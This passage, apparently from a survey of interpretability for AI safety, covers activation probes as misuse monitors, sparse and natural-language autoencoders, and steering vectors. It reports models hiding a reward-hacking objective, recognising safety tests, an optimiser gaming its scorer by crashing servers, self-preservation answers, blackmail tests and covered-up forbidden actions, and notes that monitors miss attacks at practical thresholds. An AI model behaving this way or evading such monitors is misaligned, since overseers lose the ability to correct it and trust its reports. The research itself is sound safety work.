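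AUROC also tends to overstate how well a monitor would work in practice. It averages over every possible threshold (the score above which the system raises an alarm), but a company can only use thresholds that rarely flag innocent users. With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations raised an alarm, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55 per cent. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, a probe for falsified work had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 56.8 per cent of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, and 18.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent.

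### Rebuilding the probe for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe their work as part of this history. They write that probing began as a diagnostic technique and that recent work "has adapted these diagnostic tools into active safety monitors". They tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because an attacker's question can closely resemble a network defender's, and both can resemble ordinary programming questions.

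They trained their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short. Users can give Gemini prompts of up to about a million tokens, enough for several large programs. To test the probes on such prompts, the team hid malicious requests in huge amounts of harmless code, at the beginning, at the end or just before the last program. Two existing kinds of probe missed most of these attacks. A third caught more than 98 per cent of the attacks, but wrongly flagged nearly 14 per cent of long harmless prompts.

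A probe's performance depends heavily on how it combines the scores it gives each token into a single result. The simplest method is to average them, but a short malicious request hardly changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. A probe that averaged its scores missed 99 per cent of the attacks in long prompts.

An attention probe is more sophisticated, since it learns which tokens deserve more weight. It gives each token an attention score a, and the token's share of the total weight is

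exp(a) / (the sum of exp(a) over all tokens)

In an invented example, a request of 100 tokens, each with an attention score of 5, is surrounded by code whose tokens all score 0. Since exp(5) is about 148 and exp(0) is 1, the request contributes 14,800 to the sum. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the code contributes 900, so the request gets 94 per cent of the weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the request gets less than 2 per cent. Each of its tokens still gets far more weight than a code token, but there are so many code tokens that together they get nearly all of it. The team's attention probe missed 88 per cent of the attacks in long prompts.

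Training on long prompts worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations for so many tokens don't fit in the chips' memory. The team therefore looked for designs that could be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones.

The first, MultiMax, takes the highest token score instead of an average for each of several separately learned sets of weights, then adds the results. Harmless code cannot dilute a maximum, and a MultiMax probe missed only 0.4 per cent of the long attacks. But each extra token is another chance for a false alarm, and the probe wrongly flagged nearly 8 per cent of long harmless prompts.

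The design the team selected for further experiments is a compromise. It slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes an attention-weighted average within each window, and uses the highest average. This keeps surrounding code from masking a request and makes a single odd token less likely to trigger an alarm.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
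| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Sliding-window probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The last column combines nine tests, including short prompts and conversations with several turns. It weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and the team wanted to avoid disturbing ordinary users.

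By this measure the sliding-window probe did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the margins of error are wide, and it was more than 10,000 times cheaper to run. A language model used as a monitor has to read the whole conversation again, which can double the computation needed to answer if the monitor is as large as the model it guards. A probe reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods using Google's open Gemma models. A probe that reads every layer of a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a monitor model with only 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion.

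Combining the two kinds of monitor gave the best results. In a cascade, the probe scores each prompt, lets it through if the score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and passes anything in between to a language model. Sending 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone. A cheaper setting still did better than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues' findings informed the deployment of probes in the public versions of Gemini.

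The team also used AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind project, to search for better designs. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly, tests each version automatically, and builds on the ones that score best. Starting from an ordinary attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between that probe and the best performance possible. Its final design had an overall error of 2.53 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from the sliding-window probe's. It also arrived at something like MultiMax without the researchers suggesting it.

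The search is an early case of AI doing part of the work of turning a research finding into a safety tool, but people still had to set it up and watch it. When the team used AlphaEvolve on a related task, finding prompts that would get past the monitor, some runs learned to produce prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring program counted a missing reply as a success. The team corrected the scoring and advises others to begin with small runs and check them on measures that the system isn't optimising.

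### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, and that a probe flags 95 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag 95 harmful exchanges and 9,999 harmless ones. A company that blocked every flagged exchange would block about 105 harmless exchanges for every harmful one.

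The same probe works well as a first filter. It reduces a million exchanges to about 10,100, few enough that a company can afford to check them with a more expensive language model. If that model catches 95 per cent of the remaining attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless exchanges, the two steps together flag 90 attackers and 100 innocent users.

That calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both will misjudge some of the same exchanges. But Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores overlapped less with a language-model monitor's than two language-model monitors' scores did with each other, so adding a probe to a cascade helps more than adding another language model of similar accuracy.

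Anthropic built a system of this kind to guard its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, and tested it on live traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. Anthropic can set the probe's threshold this low because a false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computing. The second stage combines its own score with the probe's, giving the probe's slightly more weight.

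Attackers who keep adapting their prompts can still get past probes, as they can past language-model monitors.

### Who reworked the probe

Safety researchers did most of the work of turning Bengio's diagnostic into a monitor. Apollo Research exists to study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme, funded the high-stakes study's first authors. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic developed the production versions. Bengio did not adapt the diagnostic himself, but he has since taken up AI safety and is a senior adviser on Barez and colleagues' survey of interpretability for safety.

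The work on truthfulness followed the first probes by roughly seven years, and the probes for deception and high stakes followed them by roughly nine. This delay is only weak evidence of neglect, because for most of that time there were no widely used chatbots to guard, and the large models on which these probes work best didn't exist.

Companies also had a financial reason to develop probes. Anthropic's earlier monitor used separate language models, which added 23 per cent to computing costs and refused 0.38 per cent of live traffic. Any company would want a cheaper monitor that annoys customers less, and reusing activations is a fairly natural way to build one. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a LessWrong round-up, noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had independently published very similar designs that month.

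So probably no single team was essential. But people without an interest in safety might not have done the same, because both teams were working on misuse and drew on earlier safety research, including McKenzie and colleagues' study. Probes also reduced an expense that existed only because the companies had decided, at least partly for safety reasons, to screen conversations for dangerous requests.

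## Sparse autoencoders and their successors

A probe can detect only a property that somebody has thought of and collected examples for. Safety researchers took up sparse autoencoders to discover which properties a model represents without choosing them in advance. The method comes from a theory about the brain. AI companies applied it to their largest models before anyone had established what it was good for, and later tests showed that it had fewer uses than its developers had hoped.

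### Sparse coding in the visual cortex

Simple cells, in the part of the cortex that first receives signals from the eyes, each respond to an edge or stripe with a particular tilt and width at one place in the field of view. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked why, and suspected that such responses were an efficient way to describe natural scenes.

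They treated a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of patterns:

I(x, y) = a₁w₁(x, y) + a₂w₂(x, y) + …

Here I is the brightness at each point, each w is a pattern shared by all photographs, and each a is the amount of that pattern in this patch. Olshausen and Field also required the amounts to be sparse. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* explains that sparse means very small and very large values occur more often than on a bell curve. In practice, a few patterns account for most of any one patch.

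Their program alternated between two steps. It held the patterns fixed and searched for the amounts of each pattern that best balanced accuracy against sparsity, then adjusted the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. The program contained no instructions about edges, yet the patterns became tilted stripes much like the ones that simple cells respond to.

In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) went on to study the case where there are more patterns than the image patch has dimensions. The same patch can then be built in many ways, and the sparsity requirement favors those that use few patterns. A larger set of patterns allows shorter descriptions, much as a larger vocabulary allows shorter sentences. Researchers call the set a dictionary, and the search for a good one dictionary learning.

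### Words and transformers

Language researchers later tried the method on word embeddings. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues converted standard embeddings into longer, sparse ones and found that people could interpret the individual dimensions more easily. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to separate the senses of ambiguous words. The embedding for "tie", for instance, combines a dictionary entry for clothing with one for sport.

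A word's embedding is the same wherever the word appears. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, the activations for a word also depend on its context. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), by Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun, proposed that these activations too are sparse sums of shared elements. The researchers learned one dictionary for several layers of a language model and interpreted each entry by reading the passages where it was most active.

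Researchers, including one of the inventors of sparse coding, first applied it to language models without a safety motive. This counts against the idea that such findings go unused until a safety researcher adopts them. But the 2021 work was a tool for visualising a network, and safety teams did not spend heavily on the method until a new hypothesis persuaded them to.

### The superposition hypothesis

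A neuron is one of the units in a layer, and its activation is a single number. Researchers who wanted to reverse-engineer networks hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, but many neurons respond to several different things and are called polysemantic. A well-known neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

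In 2022 Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* proposed that a network may represent more properties, or features, than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. This is called the superposition hypothesis.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network must represent three features. It can assign them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations, using the feature's direction as the weights, and replaces a negative result with zero. If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and each of the two has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is 0.

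Packing features in this way therefore works only if few of them are present at once. Recovering them from the activations means finding a dictionary that has more entries than there are neurons, with only a few entries active at a time. Olshausen and Field had studied this problem.

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, posted an interim report on using a sparse autoencoder to recover the features they had built into artificial data. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to small public language models. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their own results a few weeks later and credited both groups.

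The Anthropic team had first tried to build language models without superposition. They forced most neurons to stay inactive, in the extreme case allowing only one to be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Training favours such neurons because they can give a lower loss. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common features, each of which should make the model predict a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, so its loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

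### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through some restricted form. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations h from one layer of a language model and computes

f = max(0, E(h − c) + b)

ĥ = Df + c

The first line is the encoder. E is a table of weights, b and c are lists of offsets, and f holds the strength of every dictionary entry. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activations as ĥ by adding up the entries. Each column of D is the direction of one entry. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

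loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term measures the error in the reconstruction. The second charges for every active entry, and λ sets the price.

Suppose the dictionary is the three directions from the earlier example, the offsets are zero, and h is (1, 0). One unit of the first entry reproduces h exactly. Two units of the first plus one of each of the others also reproduce it, because the extra pieces cancel. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first solution and 0.4 for the second, so training leads to the simpler one. But the penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly wrong. If the first entry has a strength of 0.95 instead of 1, the squared error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.095. The total is 0.0975, which is less than the 0.1 for an exact reconstruction, so training settles on a strength slightly below the correct one.

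The main change from 1996 is the encoder. Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best amounts for every patch, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes them in a single step. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic methods but preferred the autoencoder, partly because it can handle enormous amounts of data. They used activations from 8 billion tokens. They also worried that a search might be too powerful and recover features that the language model itself cannot detect. The autoencoder's encoder closely resembles one of the model's own layers, so it should be about as good at detecting features as the model is.

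Many dictionary entries stopped responding to any input during training, so the team periodically reset them to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

Their language model had a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries and concentrated on one with 4,096. The median neuron scored 0 and the median dictionary entry scored 12 on a 14-point scale of how well a person could explain what made it active.

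Test loss shows whether an ordinary network is improving. Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time looking for an equally clear measure of a dictionary's quality and found nothing satisfactory, so they relied heavily on inspecting the dictionary's entries.

### Scaling up

In May 2024 Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. Some entries responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, others to errors in computer code, and others to deception or flattery. A month later OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4. OpenAI replaced the penalty on active entries with a rule that kept only a fixed number of the strongest ones, which removes the bias in the worked example.

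Both projects showed that the method could run on large models and produce entries people could understand, but also that it left a lot out. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's performance fell to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. An explanation based on the dictionary therefore describes a noticeably worse model, and what is missing could be important for safety. Google DeepMind's team later wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this error shows no sign of going away.

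### Discovery and detection

The strongest evidence for sparse autoencoders comes from cases in which researchers did not know what they were looking for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The model had been trained on invented research papers about flaws in reward models, such as a tendency to score recipes higher when they include chocolate, and had learned to exploit these flaws and to hide this. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective, using sparse autoencoders among other methods. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

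In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used the method to study a different problem. A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects too. The researchers compared GPT-4o's dictionary entries before and after such training. One entry, which was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, had become much stronger. The researchers found it without having to guess beforehand that something like a villain's persona would be involved. Increasing the entry's strength made an ordinary model misbehave, and reducing it made a badly trained one behave better.

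Later research makes the hidden-objective result look weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that automated investigators succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the invented papers, but failed with one trained on text without them. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a search engine for incriminating documents, and an investigator of a real model doesn't know which documents those are.

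Sparse autoencoders did worse when researchers already knew what they wanted to detect. In tests that Google DeepMind's team published in March 2025, simple linear probes on the original activations were better at detecting prompts with harmful intent, including attempts to trick a model into helping, than classifiers built from a few understandable dictionary entries. The team had expected those classifiers to cope better with unfamiliar data. It also got poor results using dictionary entries for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

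The probes had two advantages. They learned from labelled examples of the target property, whereas the autoencoder's dictionary was fixed before anyone chose a task. They could also use information that the autoencoder's reconstruction discards. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for, but that a researcher with a clear target should build a dataset for it.

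### Second thoughts about neurons

In 2026 several researchers also questioned the reason for using dictionaries at all. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the 2019 image-recognition example that introduced the idea of superposition, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues misread it. They thought the network spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but he found no later neuron that did.

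He attributes much of that network's apparent muddle to ordinary design faults. When he trained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. He thinks many neurons that seem to detect unrelated things came to do so by association. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

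*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a language model with 35 billion weights. Cammarata and the four other authors all work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Setting the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, and a second model used these to judge whether a neuron would respond to a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy. That figure comes from comparisons with random text, which is a fairly easy test.

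*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them respond. One neuron was active for a question about password-cracking software and for another about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it made the answer "John" more likely (the software is John the Ripper). Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

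These results cast doubt on the assumption that neurons were hopeless to interpret, which was a large part of the case for building dictionaries at such expense. They don't show that safety researchers were wrong to try dictionaries, since the tools for studying neurons were much weaker in 2023 and the entries that OpenAI found in GPT-4o still changed the model's behaviour. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also points out that it is unclear whether the findings apply to the leading companies' models, whose designs are unpublished.

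### Natural language autoencoders

Dictionary entries don't come with labels, so somebody has to examine the passages that activate each one and decide what they have in common. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites this difficulty as a reason to try a different kind of autoencoder, which puts the activations into words.

The method still encodes activations and rebuilds them, but the restricted form in the middle is a passage of text instead of a list of entries. It uses two language models, both initially copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations for one token and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activations.

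The two learn differently. The reconstructor trains in the ordinary way to reduce the squared error between the original activations h and its reconstruction ĥ. The verbaliser trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on

−|h − ĥ|²

The model writes several descriptions of the same activations, and training makes it more likely to produce the ones that led to better reconstructions. Researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and 1 means it is perfect.

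This reward doesn't require readable English, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In early experiments, some runs began producing garbled text while their scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each, then trained both models on these summaries. This brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from normal writing.

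To check for a private code, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the descriptions' plain meaning.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while examining Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one conversation it replied in Russian, and the method's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

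In another test, the team gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a rigged calculator that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The team confirmed this with the older tool, sparse autoencoders, by tracing the influence of their features.

The team also looked for signs that the model's activations represented a conversation as a test when its written output didn't mention one. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. The team took descriptions from 50 random tokens in each conversation and counted the conversation if any description referred to an evaluation. Two of 50 real coding sessions met this standard, and both were about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 tests, more than 5 per cent of conversations met it. On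 seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

No one can directly observe how the model interpreted the situation. But the rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it rose and fell as expected when they altered the model's activations. The measure is better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognises that it is being tested. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure indicated less awareness than the model's own writing did, apparently because the 50 tokens were rarely near the relevant sentences.

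### A benchmark, and several limits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then studied a model with the hidden objective that Marks's teams had investigated. They gave an AI agent different combinations of tools and asked it to find the root cause of the model's behaviour. Agents with natural language autoencoders could do this without seeing any of the training data, a result the team had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any combination. They revealed individual quirks, such as the chocolate, but not what connected them, which was the idea of exploiting a reward model.

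The comparison somewhat favours the newer method. Its verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the invented papers, while the sparse autoencoder was trained only on activations from generic text. This advantage is legitimate, because an auditor of a real model could also start from a copy, but it means the two methods differed in more than how they read activations. The choice of layer also mattered. When a version was trained on a later layer, its output never mentioned reward models. When agents could search only the early training data, which included the invented papers, searching worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

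The descriptions also contain many false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about a text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it might add plausible inferences that the activations don't contain, which a linear probe is too simple to do.

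The verbaliser takes too much compute for some uses. It generates about 500 tokens to describe the activations for a single token, so covering every token in a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Training a version for an open model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Probes are far better suited to checking all of a company's traffic.

Natural language autoencoders draw less on undirected findings than the other tools described so far. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method during an Anthropic fellowship. He and his colleagues credit Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, two AI safety researchers who independently proposed a similar design called Consistency Lens in 2023. They also cite earlier work on training language models to answer questions about activations. They name HyperSteer, which turns written prompts into steering vectors,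 as the closest precedent for the reconstructor. Another researcher, Chalnev, developed much the same method at about the same time, so it would probably have appeared without Anthropic's team, though perhaps not on models of this size.

### Two changes of priority

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team wrote that they had made serious tactical errors in their work on sparse autoencoders. They had judged their progress by how accurately a dictionary of a given sparsity reconstructed activations, and had improved that score without knowing how low the error had to be for any purpose. They felt they had learned little in the six months after Bricken and colleagues' paper about whether the method would give an understandable account of any activation. They learned far more once they applied it to practical tasks.

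*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites the recent example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised safety tests. Anthropic's researchers suppressed this recognition most effectively with a steering vector made from one pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. In the comments on the paper, a long-standing critic of the field called the outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed the approach's dominance partly on a culture of "genius worship".

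Anthropic continued this work for longer, and its researchers were still developing new kinds of sparse autoencoder in its June 2026 updates. By December, though, Lindsey was describing decomposing models into understandable parts as the team's historical focus. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while describing activations in text was proving workable. Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools of this kind, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Lindsey also points to a growing need to explain real misconduct by models, including attempts to cover up actions they had been told not to take.

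Some of the early scaling is easy to defend. A one-layer language model has no hidden objectives to find, and researchers only later developed good methods for planting them in larger models. OpenAI's team also needed a dictionary for GPT-4o to find the persona entry as they did. But the tests that went badly could have come sooner. Linear probes and the practice of measuring them on labelled data had existed since 2016, so anyone with a sparse autoencoder could have compared it with a probe in 2023.

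The researchers who built RLHF and misuse probes could test their methods on the intended task from the beginning. Christiano and colleagues could check their agents against a game's true score, and Kramár and colleagues could count missed attacks. The teams working on sparse autoencoders mostly had reconstruction error and the impression that the learned features made sense. On that evidence, they went from 512 neurons to GPT-4 in eight months.

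## Steering a model by adding vectors to its activations

Probes and sparse autoencoders help researchers find what a model's activations contain. Steering changes those activations while the model runs, which changes what the model writes. The arithmetic is about as simple as a probe's and came from research on word meanings.

### Arithmetic with words and faces

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues were trying to train better word embeddings on more text. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) describes a somewhat surprising regularity in these embeddings, which were trained only to predict neighbouring words. If you subtract the embedding for "man" from the one for "king" and add the one for "woman", the closest embedding to the result is the one for "queen". *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) gives the example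 of "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France", which is closest to "Paris".

Alec Radford and colleagues then tried the same arithmetic on an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015), they credit Mikolov's group with the idea. They took the numbers for a man with glasses, subtracted those for a man without glasses, added those for a woman without glasses, and got pictures of a woman with glasses. According to a survey of image generators, *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021), this worked badly with one example of each kind but properly with the average of three. Radford's group hoped this method would reduce the data needed to generate pictures of a chosen kind.

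### The first steering vectors

A language model has different activations for every token and at every layer, so it is less obvious which numbers to subtract. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), Subramani, Suresh and Peters looked for a vector that would make a small version of GPT-2 produce a given sentence when added to the model's activations. To find one, they used the same gradual adjustment that trains a network, but adjusted only the vector, not the model's weights. They called the result a steering vector.

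When they added the vector in the model's middle layers, the model reproduced the sentences almost perfectly, scoring 100 on a 100-point measure of overlap. The score was 34 when they added the vector at the input and 7 when they added it just before the output.

Subramani and colleagues then took steering vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the difference to a sentence's steering vector could reverse the sentence's sentiment. "The desserts were very bland" didn't change until they multiplied the difference by 1.5, when "bland" became "tasty". When they tried to turn positive sentences negative, multiplying by 1.5 changed praise for a taste into a garbled loop about bitterness, and multiplying by 2 produced a fluent complaint. They wanted to control the text that models generate, which they thought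 many applications would require.

### The recipe

In 2023 several groups dropped the search for a vector for each sentence. They ran the model on contrasting prompts and subtracted the activations themselves:

v = (average h on prompts that show a behaviour) − (average h on prompts that show its opposite)

new h = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

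Suppose a layer has only three activations. Two prompts that show flattery give (2, 1, 4) and (4, 1, 2), which average (3, 1, 3). Two that show frankness give (1, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 3), which average (1, 2, 3). The steering vector is the difference, (2, −1, 0). If the activations on a new prompt are (1, 2, 5) and α is 1.5, steering changes them to (4, 0.5, 5). If α is −1.5, they become (−2, 3.5, 5).

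The third activation varies among the flattering prompts but is unrelated to flattery, and averaging removes it from the vector. Using only the first prompt of each kind would have given (1, 0, 1), which changes the third activation and fails to change the second. Radford's group probably needed three pictures of each kind for the same reason.

The same vector can detect the behaviour. Multiplying each activation by the matching entry of v and adding the results gives a score of 5 for the flattering average and 0 for the frank one. The vector is therefore a linear probe that needs no training beyond taking averages.

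Steering also requires almost no extra computation. Adding a constant to a layer's output has the same effect as changing the layer's offsets, so a developer can build the vector into the model permanently.

### Four papers in 2023

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) began by training probes to tell true answers from false ones, using the outputs of a model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information between tokens. The answers were to questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best probe was right 83 per cent of the time. The model's own answers were about 40 percentage points less accurate, so its activations contained information about the truth that its answers didn't reflect.

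The researchers therefore pushed the activations of the 48 or so heads most informative about truth towards truth. On a score that rewards answers for being both true and informative, a small chat model called Alpaca rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. The score includes informativeness because a model can avoid every falsehood by declining to comment, and stronger steering made the model decline more often.

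Li and colleagues also compared steering directions. The original LLaMA model scored 30.5 per cent without steering, 34.8 per cent when steered along the probe's weights, and 42.3 per cent when steered along the difference of averages. The difference of averages probably works better because it points from where one group's activations lie to where the other's do, whereas a probe's weights only have to separate the two groups.

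*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simplest version, which makes a vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". A vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL mention them in over 90 per cent of its continuations, up from about 2 per cent. Steering had a smaller effect on toxic language, reducing an automatic toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 on one model and from 0.114 to 0.108 on a newer one.

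In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues drew on cognitive neuroscience and explicitly targeted safety problems, including honesty and power-seeking. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, December 2023) applied the averaged method to seven behaviours that worry safety researchers. Each pair of prompts repeated a multiple-choice question, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with a different answer filled in. The two prompts differed only in the final letter, so most other differences cancelled out. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics chip.

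On questions about self-preservation, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights gave an average probability of 0.35 to the answer that favoured its own survival. Adding the self-preservation vector raised this to 0.63, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.28. Instructing the model to show the behaviour raised the probability to 0.52, and combining the instruction with the vector raised it to 0.78. The sycophancy vector had little effect on multiple-choice answers, and adding it made them slightly less sycophantic. Larger multiples of any vector reduced the quality of the model's writing.

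### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated version. Given the name and description of a trait, a program writes prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite, then takes the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the work and tested the method on two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They concentrated on three traits they called evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts).

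Researchers can use the vectors to monitor a model, since the one for evil becomes active before the model writes an evil reply. The vectors are also useful in training, where bad data in one area can change a model's behavior in others. For example, training on wrong answers to math questions can make a model more sycophantic. Subtracting the trait's vector after training reversed this change but made the model less capable.

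Adding the vector during training worked better. Suppose the bad examples would train the model to shift its activations by v. If researchers add v themselves, the model already fits the examples better, so its errors are smaller and training changes its weights less. They stop adding v when training ends. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine and found that it limited the bad traits with little or no loss on a standard test of knowledge.

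The vectors can also screen data before training. The team applied them to about a million real chatbot conversations and trained models on the samples that most strongly activated a trait's vector. Those models showed more of the trait than models trained on random samples. A language model used as a judge had not flagged some of the samples as harmful, including requests for romantic role-play, which activated the sycophancy vector.

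It is unclear whether the vectors in such monitors still work when the model is playing another character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a conference paper, reports that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the persona the model adopts. A monitor built on the usual assistant persona may therefore work less well as the model departs from that persona, which is when a developer most needs it. A follow-up project from Anthropic monitors that departure directly, using a single direction associated with assistant-like behaviour.

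### Checking Claude Sonnet 4.5

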